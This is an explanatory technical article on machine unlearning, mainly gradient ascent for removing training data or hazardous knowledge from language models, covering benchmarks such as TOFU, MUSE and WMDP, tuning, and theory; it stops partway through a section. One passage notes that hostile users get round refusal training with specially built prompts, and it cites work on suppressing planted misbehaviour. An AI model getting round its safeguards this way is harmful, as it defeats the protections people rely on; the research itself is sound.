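# Approximate unlearning by gradient ascent and what it guarantees

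## What removing data from a trained model means

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data's influence from a trained model. The most direct method is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, but this is too expensive to do for every request when the model is large. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights, aiming for a model close to the one retraining would have produced. The simplest way to do this is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the model's error on the unwanted data. Researchers first studied unlearning on small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and now study it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

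### How training data enter the weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a language model, the function takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training uses a measure of how wrong those probabilities are, called the loss. For a single token, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss on a whole answer is the average over its tokens.

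Training starts from random weights. At each step the training program draws an example x (in practice a small batch of them), computes the loss ℓ, and then computes the gradient ∇ℓ, which lists how fast the loss would rise with each weight. It moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

w_new = w_old − η ∇ℓ(x; w_old)

Here η is a small constant called the learning rate. The procedure is called gradient descent, and one pass through the data is called an epoch. Developers usually pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set chosen for a particular purpose.

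Deleting an example from the stored dataset does nothing to the weights. One might hope to log each update and take it back later, but two steps are enough to see why that fails. Suppose training starts at w₀ and uses example a, then example b:

w₁ = w₀ − η ∇ℓ(a; w₀)

w₂ = w₁ − η ∇ℓ(b; w₁)

Cancelling a's logged update leaves w₀ − η ∇ℓ(b; w₁). Training on b alone would have given w₀ − η ∇ℓ(b; w₀). The results differ because a had already shifted the weights when the program computed b's gradient. In a real run, every update after a's first appearance depends on a in this way.

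*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this dependence as one of four obstacles. Another is that nobody has an efficient way to measure how one example changed a deep network's weights; the known estimates need second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Training is also random, since the program shuffles the data into random batches and parallel hardware may process them in an unpredictable order. Finally, many different settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well, so there is no single correct set of weights to go back to.

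### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set is the part of the training data whose influence someone wants to remove. The retain set is the rest. A retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone and is the standard for judging removal.

Training is random, so retraining twice gives two different models, and unlearning has to be judged by comparing distributions of models. Unlearning is exact when its output has the same distribution as the retrained model, a definition that Yoon, Jun and No (2026) restate for language models in *Position*. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that different data can also produce the same weights, so inspecting one model's weights cannot establish what data it was trained on.

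A model retrained without the data can still score well above zero on questions about it. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, asked models questions about a set of news articles and scored the replies from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the right answers. A model trained on the articles scored 63.9. A model that had never seen them scored 33.1, because a reply can share words with the right answer through general knowledge, guesswork or repetition of the question. That 33.1 is the standard for unlearning, so an unlearned model that scored zero would be further from it than one that scored 30.

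### Exact unlearning, from subtraction to sharding

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang proposed a way to avoid retraining for fairly simple learning algorithms in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They rewrote the algorithm so that the model depended on the data only through a small number of sums, which they stored. To remove an example, they subtracted its terms from the sums and recomputed the model. For example, the operator of a spam filter based on word counts can subtract one email's words from the totals. On a detector of malicious JavaScript, removing one polluted sample took over a day by retraining but less than a second by subtraction. Besides protecting privacy, they wanted to repair systems that attackers had fed with false examples and to remove noise, such as searches a friend makes on a borrowed laptop.

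Gradient descent on a neural network does not reduce to a few fixed sums, because each gradient depends on all the updates before it. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) put the general problem in the form that the field still uses. The paper starts from an email in which the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people, told researchers that some participants had withdrawn their data. It requires that a deletion leave a model equal in distribution to one trained without the deleted point. It gives two algorithms that meet this requirement for k-means clustering, which groups data points around a few centres. One of them rounds the centres to a coarse grid, so that removing one point seldom changes them and the program can usually skip the recomputation. Across six datasets, the two algorithms ran on average more than 100 times faster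 than the ordinary one. The paper describes approximate deletion as a natural relaxation and leaves it for later work.

Bourtoule and colleagues developed an exact method that does work for neural networks, if the developer plans for it before training. Their scheme, SISA, splits the data into non-overlapping shards, trains a model on each one independently, and combines their predictions by voting. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, so with 20 equal shards, one removal takes about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining. Saving each model's weights at intervals during training reduces the computation further, because retraining can restart from the last save before the example was introduced.

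The measured gains were smaller than that arithmetic suggests, since multiple requests tend to be spread across several shards. With 20 shards and 50 save points in each, SISA handled 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA was 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. Accuracy there fell by 19.45 points, because a model trained on a small shard of a difficult dataset is weak. Starting each shard's model from an already trained network reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, though the data used for that earlier training are outside the shards.

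Large language models owe much of their ability to training a single model on a very large amount of data, which sharding gives up. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, calls this the method's main drawback but wonders whether newer techniques for merging models might revive it. Work on sharding continues at small scale. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses it to delete whole categories from convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier.

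### Approximate unlearning and what it costs

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and alters its weights to bring it close to the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues define it as keeping the distance between the two models, under a chosen measure, within a set tolerance. A popular choice is the (ε, δ) bound from differential privacy, which limits what any one person's data can reveal. The term is also commonly used for methods with no proven bound, so Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sort approximate methods by the strength of their guarantees and include a class for those that have none.

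Gradient ascent is attractive because it takes much less computation than retraining. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on 4,000 question-answer pairs and then tried to remove 40 of them. Fine-tuning again without the 40 takes five epochs over 3,960 pairs, or 19,800 presentations of an example, while five epochs of gradient ascent over the 40 takes 200. The gap would be larger if the 40 pairs had been part of the pretraining text, because exact removal would then mean repeating pretraining as well.

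### Three kinds of request

Some requests concern personal data, as when a patient leaves a study or a private person asks a company to erase records under a law such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Others concern copyrighted text, such as a novel or a newspaper's archive that a developer used without a licence. Liu calls both access revocation, in which somebody takes back permission to use their data. The person asking can usually point to particular documents, but not always to all the relevant text. A newspaper, for example, can list its articles but not every quotation and paraphrase of them elsewhere on the web.

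Requests to remove hazardous knowledge don't come with a list of training examples. A developer or a government wants a model that cannot help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, but the relevant knowledge is spread across textbooks, research papers and forum posts, most of them harmless individually. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the target as an entire domain, whereas earlier methods had mostly targeted specific samples or facts. Someone must also decide where the domain ends, because no dataset defines the boundary. Yoon and colleagues, for example, ask whether removing help with bomb-making covers only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry too. Without a defined forget set, there is no retain set either, and so no retrained model to compare with. In practice, researchers pick a collection of texts on the subject and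 treat it as the forget set.

### Alignment fine-tuning

Developers routinely use alignment fine-tuning to stop a model from giving certain answers. After pretraining, they train it further to prefer some responses over others, for example by showing it pairs of replies to the same question and raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. This can teach the model to refuse requests. Li and colleagues call refusal training the primary safeguard against harmful requests, but note that hostile users can get round it with specially built prompts. The same technique can imitate forgetting. Maini and colleagues replaced each answer in their forget set with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer", then trained the model on the result together with examples from the retain set. Such training aims to change what the model says when asked, and takes no account of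 how a model without the data would behave.

### The three main test beds

*K-Bench* (2026) describes TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the dominant benchmarks for unlearning in language models. The *OpenUnlearning* (2025) toolkit runs all three.

TOFU contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write the biographies from preset attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions. In an earlier trial without presets, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often used words like "whispers" and "tides". Because the authors are invented, a model can have learned about them only from fine-tuning, which the experimenter fully controls. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, gave answers whose word overlap with the correct ones rose from 0.36 before fine-tuning to 0.98 after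 it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The forget set holds 1, 5 or 10% of the data, which is 2, 10 or 20 invented authors. The benchmark limits compute to an amount proportional to the size of the forget set, so a method cannot simply retrain the model. Questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts measure how much unlearning damages the model's other knowledge. The evaluation reuses the questions from training, so a method might disrupt only the model's answers to that exact wording; *OpenUnlearning* adds paraphrased questions for this reason.

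MUSE uses real text, and much more of it. In its News half, the forget set is 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles and the retain set is another 1.6 million, with a third group of articles kept out of training for comparison. In its Books half, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about it, so a method has to remove the novels but keep knowledge of their world. The paper gives the size of the Books forget set as 1.1 million tokens in one table and 3.3 million in another. Lee and colleagues chose base models that had not been trained on the material. The BBC articles date from after the release of Llama 2, and the pretraining data of the model used for Books did not contain the novels.

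MUSE evaluates unlearning on six criteria. Three reflect what the data's owner would want: the model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training set. The other three matter to whoever runs the model, which should stay useful after unlearning, while the method should work on large forget sets and over successive removal requests.

TOFU and MUSE both supply a retrained model, which takes little compute to produce because it repeats only the fine-tuning. In both benchmarks, the forget set is also data that the model was trained on for a few epochs at the end of its training. Liu considers fine-tuning data much easier to unlearn than pretraining data, so a good result on either benchmark is weak evidence about unlearning pretraining data.

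WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests for hazardous knowledge with four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, but the version of *The WMDP Benchmark* in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference ICML 2024 has 3,668. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing dangerous material, the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to, borders on or is a component of truly hazardous knowledge. The aim of unlearning is to lower accuracy on these questions while keeping scores on general tests high.

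*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that Zephyr-7B, the model researchers commonly use for WMDP, was never fine-tuned on the forget data, so whatever it can answer comes from its general training. The stand-in forget set consists of biology papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. No retrained model exists for comparison. A fall in accuracy to 25%, the level of guessing, shows that the model can no longer pick the right option, and Yoon and colleagues therefore class WMDP as a measure of capability suppression.

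## Running gradient ascent on the data to be removed

Gradient ascent needs very little beyond the code that trained the model. Whoever runs it goes through five steps:

1. Fix the forget set. Collect the exact text to remove and cut it into pieces short enough for the model to process. If the data are questions and answers, the loss usually covers only the answers.
2. Compute the current model's loss on a batch of examples from the forget set.
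3. Compute the gradient of that loss and move the weights along it, where training would have moved them against it.
4. Repeat with a chosen step size (the learning rate) up to a chosen number of steps.
5. Stop when some measure on the forget set reaches a target, or when the steps run out.

For a single example x, the update is

w_new = w_old + η ∇ℓ(x; w_old)

It differs from the training update only in the plus sign. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

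```
w ← weights of the trained model
repeat at most T times:
    B ← next batch from the forget set
    L ← average loss on B of the model with weights w
    w ← w + η · (gradient of L at w)
    if the stopping measure has reached its target: stop
return w
```

Most programmers implement gradient ascent by multiplying the loss by −1 and leaving the rest of the training code unchanged. The procedure needs no retain set and no record of the original training, and each step takes as much computation as a step of fine-tuning. Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* that ascent on 2,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens takes about 370,000 times less computation than retraining Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights.

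### Why ascent does not undo training

Gradient ascent does not reverse even a single step of gradient descent, although *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) describes it as doing so. Suppose the last step of training used example x and moved the weights from w₉ to w₁₀ by subtracting η ∇ℓ(x; w₉). Ascent starts at w₁₀, so it adds η ∇ℓ(x; w₁₀), which is a different vector. If training used the example thousands of steps earlier, the two gradients may have little in common.

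To find out what would have to be added back, Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, rewrote the result of training in terms of the initial weights. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure.) Combining the two training steps shown earlier, on example a and then on example b, gives

w₂ = w₀ − η ∇ℓ(a; w₀) − η ∇ℓ(b; w₁)

A Taylor expansion replaces the last gradient with b's gradient at w₀ plus a correction:

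w₂ ≈ w₀ − η ∇ℓ(a; w₀) − η ∇ℓ(b; w₀) + η² H_b ∇ℓ(a; w₀)

H_b is the matrix of second derivatives of b's loss at w₀, and it describes how b's gradient changes as the weights move. Over t steps the same expansion gives

w_t ≈ w₀ − η Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ; w₀) + corrections

In the sum, the order of the examples makes no difference, and each example contributes its own gradient at the initial weights, once per epoch. To first order, then, removing an example x* means adding those gradients back:

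w_unlearned = w_t + (η m / k) ∇ℓ(x*; w₀)

where m is the number of epochs and k the batch size. Thudi and colleagues call this single-gradient unlearning. It requires a saved copy of the initial weights, which can be those of a pretrained model if the example came in during fine-tuning.

The corrections, which include x*'s effect on every later gradient, stay in the model. With a batch size of one, calculating all the terms that involve x* takes at least as much computation as training did. The corrections also grow with longer training. On an image classifier, their estimated size and the measured distance from a retrained model rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.93.

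Gradient ascent uses the gradient at the final weights, ∇ℓ(x*; w_t), instead of the gradient at the initial weights, ∇ℓ(x*; w₀), so it does not remove even the first-order part. The difference is greatest for a memorised example, which the model predicts badly at the initial weights, where the gradient is large, and almost perfectly at the final weights, where the gradient is close to zero. The experimental section of *Unrolling SGD* prints its update with the gradient at the final weights, which would make it a single step of ascent, but the paper's derivation only supports using the initial weights.

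### How the push grows as the token becomes less likely

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. If the correct token has probability p, the loss on that token is −log p, and its derivative with respect to the token's logit is −(1 − p). An ascent step with learning rate η, taken directly on the logits, therefore lowers the correct token's logit by η(1 − p).

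The push is 0.01η at p = 0.99, 0.5η at p = 0.5 and 0.99η at p = 0.01. Ascent therefore barely moves a token that the model has memorised and pushes hardest on one that the model has almost stopped predicting. Training, by contrast, slows down by itself, because its push on the correct token shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1.

Gradient ascent is slow while the model is confident in the correct token, then speeds up, as a toy example shows. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens and each step changes their logits directly, with a learning rate of η = 0.1. Lowering the correct token's probability p from 0.99 to 0.5 takes about 515 steps, and going from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 28 more. After that, each step adds about 0.2 to the loss for as long as the run continues, because −log p has no upper limit as p approaches zero. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also points out that the objective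 has no upper limit, and notes that it can be raised by either lowering the correct token's logit or raising the others.

Each gradient ascent step lowers the memorised token's logit and raises every other token's logit by the learning rate η times that token's own probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. At first this moves probability from the memorised token to the others. Once the memorised token's probability is close to zero, further steps keep widening the most likely token's lead, which may be why models that have been through too much ascent often repeat one word or symbol. In a real network, the same weights produce every prediction, so large updates on the forget set also disturb predictions on unrelated text.

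These numbers depend on the optimizer. Many developers use Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's recent size. This enlarges the early steps, when the raw gradients are tiny, but it does not recover the directions that training originally took.

### NegGrad on image classifiers

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, used the sign flip as a baseline for their own method, which adds noise to the weights. They called the baseline Negative Gradient, which later papers often shorten to NegGrad. They trained small networks to recognise ten kinds of object or the faces of ten celebrities, then tried to remove either 100 images from one class or the whole class.

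Their version trained on the full dataset for ten more epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 and reversed the gradient only for images in the forget set. It was an early form of descent-ascent, which combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They also capped the forget-set loss at the level of random guessing, about 2.3 for ten classes, to keep it from diverging.

When the forget set was 100 images, NegGrad had no measurable effect on accuracy. The network made no errors on those images before or after NegGrad, while retrained networks got 15.3% of the faces and 19.3% of the objects wrong. This was probably partly because the gradients on memorised images were tiny, and partly because ordinary training on the rest of the class still reinforced the network's recognition of similar images. When the forget set was the whole class, there was no such training to counteract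 the ascent, and the error on that class rose from zero to about 100%, the same as for a retrained network. But after a short period of further training, the network recognised the class again.

### Memorised passages in language models

In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) applied gradient ascent to GPT-Neo, a family of open language models pretrained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. The passages to be removed came from a public list of 15,000, each 200 tokens long, that are fairly easy to extract from models trained on the Pile. They removed between 1 and 128 passages at a time, with no retain set and a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Each batch held the entire forget set, so one epoch was one update.

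Their stopping rule used two measures, extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy. For extraction likelihood, they gave the model the opening of a passage, let it continue, and calculated the share of ten-token runs in its continuation that appeared in the real remainder, averaging over every possible length of opening. Memorisation accuracy is the share of the passage's tokens that the model's top guess gets right. They stopped when both measures had fallen to the model's averages on 10,000 passages it had never seen. For the 1.3-billion-weight model, the averages were 5.7% for extraction likelihood and 33.3% for memorisation accuracy.

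The table gives their results for removing 32 passages at once, averaged over five random choices of passages. On most of the benchmarks, the model chooses among given answers, while on the dialogue tasks it is scored on text it writes.

| GPT-Neo size | Extraction likelihood (%) | Memorisation accuracy (%) | Nine benchmarks (% correct) | Four dialogue tasks (score) | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
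| 125 million | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.8 |

Larger models reached the target in fewer updates and lost less performance. But a benchmark average can miss some of the damage. In the middle row, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average hardly changed, while its dialogue score fell by a quarter. Ascent also raised the models' loss on ordinary text. Jang and colleagues suggest that it flattens the probabilities without changing which token is most likely, and a multiple-choice benchmark would largely miss that.

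The damage depended heavily on how many passages the researchers removed at once. Removing 128 together lowered the largest model's benchmark average from 52.3% to a mean of about 44% across five runs, and to 34.8% in the worst run. Splitting the same 128 passages into four groups and removing one group after another caused almost no loss. The later groups needed only one or two updates each, which the researchers attribute to similarities among the passages. The damage also varied with the type of text: ten updates on eight passages lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average by 0.4 percentage points when the passages were corporate emails and by 4.5 points when they were patent descriptions.

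The stopping rule may require more forgetting than retraining would produce, because its target is an average over unseen text of every kind, and some text is easy to predict without having seen it. One of the texts to be removed was a publisher's list of office addresses, which follows a regular pattern, so a model retrained without it might still score above the average. The runs also overshot the target, ending with extraction likelihoods of 1 to 2%, compared with 5 to 6% for unseen text. Before ascent, the model reproduced the rest of the address list perfectly. Afterward, it produced "PublishersPublishers" and lines such as "Level two: Great."

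### Whole documents, and a target for the loss

Two years later, Yao, Chien and colleagues tried to remove much more data. The developers of Yi-6B gave them samples of its pretraining data, from which they drew three forget sets: 500 academic papers, 2,000 code files and 100 books. Each set came to roughly 1,900 to 3,000 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens.

They could not retrain the model to find out what its loss on the forget set should be, so they estimated it from new documents of the same kind, published too late to have been in the training data. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among three tokens. They then adjusted the learning rate until one epoch of ascent brought the forget set's perplexity close to that of the new documents.

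Gradient ascent raised perplexity on the code files from 2.40 to 3.53, against a target of 3.42, while perplexity on a general sample of training text rose only from 9.24 to 9.31. On the books, it raised perplexity from 7.62 to 9.64, against a target of 10.11. The academic papers were a poor test because there was almost nothing to remove. The model's perplexity on the 500 papers from its training data (3.65) was already close to its perplexity on new ones (3.69).

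Ascent pushed perplexity past its target but moved the model's accuracy on the code files only about a third of the way to its accuracy on new code. Before ascent, the model's top guess was right for 80.7% of the tokens in the files, compared with 72.9% on new code. After ascent, it was still right for 78.2% of the tokens in the files. The 1 − p factor would produce this pattern, because ascent barely changes confidently memorised tokens but makes already doubtful tokens very unlikely, which is enough to raise the average loss. A retrained model would presumably be a little less sure of many tokens instead.

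Setting the target this way also assumes that new documents are as predictable as the old ones would be to a model that had never seen the old ones. This is only roughly true, because programming habits and research topics change. The method is still better than choosing a number of epochs by habit, since it gives the run a specific loss to reach. That loss may be quite close to the starting loss. For the code files, average loss had to rise by only 0.35.

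### Too little and too much

If a run stops too early, the weights change slightly but the model still completes the memorised passages. In a trial with 32 passages, Jang and colleagues found that lower learning rates preserved the 1.3-billion-parameter model's abilities but did not bring the passages down to the forgetting threshold within ten epochs. Higher rates reached the threshold sooner but substantially damaged those abilities.

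If gradient ascent runs too long, the model stops producing coherent text. Yao, Xu and Liu ran it on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, using harmful question-and-answer pairs. After about 1,000 batches, the model answered harmful questions with only blank space or gibberish, and it could no longer answer harmless ones either. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed "### Answer:" over and over.

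The same experiment shows why the loss alone can be a bad signal for stopping. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful replies had climbed above 60, but the model was still producing harmful replies. Guessing evenly among OPT's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 10.8, so the model assigned those particular replies a far lower probability than uniform guessing would. But a harmful question has countless possible harmful answers, and the loss only covers the wordings in the forget set. To address this, the researchers kept training well after the loss had shot up, which also ruined the model's other answers. Their full method adds terms to the objective to protect ordinary behaviour.

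They wanted the model's output to differ as much as possible from the harmful replies and did not try to match a retrained model, which is the aim of data removal. For that aim, a loss of 60 is a sign that the run should have stopped long before.

### Choosing the step size

Recent papers agree that runs should be short and steps small, though the numbers vary with the model and optimizer. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes ascent as often effective on small forget sets and usually limited to a few epochs, because longer runs make the model unusable. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) ran three epochs over 500 examples of a planted misbehaviour, alongside ordinary training on other examples. Its learning rate started at 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate Jang and colleagues used, and decreased steadily. A falling rate makes sense for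 ascent because the gradients grow during the run.

When a run also includes ordinary training on the retain set, the ascent steps are generally smaller than the descent steps. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, multiply the ascent gradient by a factor between 0 and 1 before combining it with the descent gradient. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) instead alternates the two, with two epochs of ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retain set. For an image classifier, its learning rate was 0.001 during ascent and peaked at 0.1 during fine-tuning. For a model trained on Shakespeare, the two rates were 0.05 and 0.1. Even the smallest of these rates, 0.001, is 20 times the rate that Jang and colleagues used on GPT-Neo, so a rate used for one kind of model can't be assumed to suit another.

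Yao, Chien and colleagues recommend dividing the forget set into batches large enough that one epoch takes about four updates. More updates made their runs unstable, and with fewer, each update averaged over so many sequences that it lost the detail of individual ones. They then try learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, first at wide intervals and then at finer ones around the rate that comes closest to the target perplexity. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) runs five trials per method, with rates spaced on a logarithmic scale and all other settings fixed. It postpones this search until it can run the full number of epochs, because a single epoch doesn't reliably indicate the right rate.

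Two further papers tested learning rates on their own methods, so their results apply to plain ascent only by analogy. *Scrub It Out!* (2025), which removes sensitive passages from models that write code, found that too high a rate clearly reduced the models' usefulness, while the method's other settings made little difference within reasonable ranges. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that higher rates reached the method's stopping point in fewer steps, while lower rates gave finer control over where to stop because more intermediate versions of the model fell near the threshold. This finer control should matter even more for plain ascent, which can pass through the useful range in a handful of steps.

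The operator can save the weights every few updates, or after every update if the run has only four, then go back to the earliest version that meets the target on the forget set and check the text it generates on unrelated prompts. The operator has to repeat this search when the forget set changes size. When Yao, Chien and colleagues enlarged a forget set of code from 512 to 8,192 sequences and kept all other settings fixed, perplexity rose exponentially on both that set and general text.

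## When ascent approaches a retrained model and when it moves away

Tuning the learning rate by trial and error assumes that some setting brings gradient ascent close to the retrained model. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that in some simple models a single ascent step of the right size nearly reaches a valid solution for the retained data. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) proves that descent-ascent can end farther from the retrained model than the original model was. These results are compatible because they concern different data and different procedures.

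### A step that subtracts one example

Melamed and colleagues study binary classifiers with labels +1 and −1. The classifier computes a number N(θ, x) from its weights θ and the input x, and predicts the label from that number's sign. The margin is this number multiplied by the true label y. A correct prediction has a positive margin, which grows with the classifier's confidence. The paper covers linear classifiers, where N is a weighted sum of the inputs, and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

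The proof relies on an earlier result about where training leads. Once the loss of such a classifier is low enough, further training in very small steps turns the weights towards a solution of the max-margin problem: find the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. For a linear classifier there is only one solution. For a network, training may instead approach a point that merely satisfies the problem's first-order conditions, known as the KKT conditions after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. In words, they are:

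- Every training example has a margin of at least 1.
- Each example i has a multiplier λᵢ, which is zero or positive, and the weights are the sum of the examples' contributions, λᵢ yᵢ ∇N(θ, xᵢ).
- An example has a positive multiplier only if its margin is exactly 1, so examples that the classifier gets right more confidently contribute nothing.

Training for a finite time satisfies these conditions only approximately. Melamed and colleagues write ε for the permitted error in the sum and δ for the permitted error in the last condition. These are not the ε and δ of differential privacy. They call an unlearning method (ε, δ, τ)-successful if, whichever example it removes, the resulting weights have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − τ with some weights that satisfy the conditions on the remaining data to within ε and δ. Cosine similarity compares only the weights' directions, which is enough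 because multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't change any prediction.

A linear classifier that meets this criterion with very small ε, δ and τ is close to the retrained model, since there is only one solution. For a network, many sets of weights can satisfy the conditions, so a method can meet the criterion without approaching the weights that retraining would have produced. Melamed and colleagues therefore describe their criterion as a necessary condition for unlearning.

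The step itself is easiest to follow in the linear case, where the weights are approximately

w = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λₘyₘxₘ

To remove example l, one subtracts λₗyₗxₗ. The gradient of the loss on that example points in the direction of −yₗxₗ, so a single ascent step does exactly this subtraction if its size is

η = λₗ / |ℓ′(qₗ)|

where qₗ is the example's margin and ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at that margin. Dividing by the slope compensates for the small gradient on an example that the model already classifies confidently. The method resembles Cao and Yang's subtraction from stored sums, except that retraining would also adjust the other multipliers, which this step leaves alone.

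Subtracting one term also changes the margin of every retained example, by λₗ times the inner product of the two inputs. The proof therefore assumes that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. With m training examples, the inner product between two different inputs may not exceed ε_d/(4m) in the linear case, where ε_d is below 0.1. For a network with n hidden units, the limit is ε_d/(4mn), with ε_d at most 0.01. Every input must also have a squared length within 10% of 1. Under these assumptions, a step in the linear case lowers a retained example's margin by at most 0.6ε_d/m.

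The same step reduces the linear classifier's margin on the removed example from about 1 to about 0. A classifier retrained on the remaining examples, which are nearly unrelated to the removed one, would also have a margin near 0 on it. Further ascent would make the margin large and negative, so the original classifier would misclassify the removed example and move away from the retrained classifier.

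### How much the guarantee covers

The orthogonality condition is far too strict for any ordinary dataset to satisfy. For 10 examples and a network with 400 hidden units, the theorem requires inner products of at most 0.000000625. Two random inputs with 1,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.03, and random inputs would need more than two trillion dimensions to reach the required level. Melamed and colleagues tested their step on networks of this size, trained on 10 random 1,000-dimensional inputs. They varied the step from zero to 1.5 times the prescribed size, and large deviations from that size gave a worse solution for the retained data. This is encouraging evidence that the step works outside the conditions of the proof, though only on a tiny artificial problem.

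A high cosine similarity also means little when the dataset is large. If m inputs are exactly orthogonal and have length 1, the original linear classifier has a cosine similarity of √(1 − 1/m) with the one retrained with one example removed. That is 0.95 for 10 examples and 0.9995 for 1,000. Melamed and colleagues prove that leaving the model unchanged meets their criterion only if τ is at least C/m − C(ε_d + ε), for some positive constant C. This bound is positive only when ε_d + ε is smaller than 1/m, so the result distinguishes unlearning from doing nothing only if the data are very close to orthogonal and the solution is very accurate.

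The result extends from one example to a subset of k. The operator adds up the k gradients, giving each a step size based on its own multiplier. In the linear case, the bound on cosine similarity keeps the same form, while the possible change in each retained margin grows in proportion to k. The paper proves a similar extension for networks. People usually run a slightly different procedure, averaging the loss over a batch and applying one learning rate to all of it. To use the prescribed step sizes, the operator would have to estimate the multipliers, which depend on how the trained weights decompose over the whole training set.

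Melamed and colleagues also give a setting in which the step does not harm predictions on new data. The inputs come from two opposite clusters, one for each class, with enough random variation that any two inputs are still nearly orthogonal. Both the original and the unlearned network classify new inputs correctly with high probability, because each retained example still helps a little in recognising others in its cluster.

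### Retrained models usually recognise examples removed at random

If someone picks the forget set at random, the retrained model will usually do about as well on it as on any other new data from the same source. This is why Golatkar and colleagues' retrained networks still classified more than 80% of the 100 removed images correctly. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues state the point as a bound. If the forget set F is a random sample, then for a retrained model

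P(|accuracy on test data − accuracy on F| ≥ g) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|g²)

where |F| is the number of examples in the forget set and g is any gap between the two accuracies. For 500 removed examples, the probability of a gap of 10 percentage points or more is less than 1 in 10,000. For 10 examples the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information, so a small forget set can easily be harder or easier than average.

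Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, prove a related result for the average loss. If the removed examples are chosen at random, the retrained model's expected loss on them equals its expected loss on new data. This holds for any training procedure that uses only the retained data. An unlearned model that gets all the removed examples wrong has therefore moved past the retrained model, as with the news questions in MUSE.

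This still allows a small amount of ascent, since a model is usually more accurate on its training data than on test data, and unlearning should close that gap. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues go further and conclude that unlearning a random set is impossible without degrading the model. Their bound alone doesn't establish this. It gives the accuracy an unlearned model should have on the forget set, which is useful as a stopping point, but it doesn't rule out reaching that accuracy without damage.

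### Where descent-ascent ends up

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also analyse a form of logistic regression, a linear classifier, that can be solved exactly. They use the loss e^(−q), where q is the margin, plus a ridge penalty (r/2)‖w‖² that keeps the weights small. In the simplest version, each example has one nonzero input, equal to its label, so each weight depends only on the examples whose nonzero input is at its coordinate.

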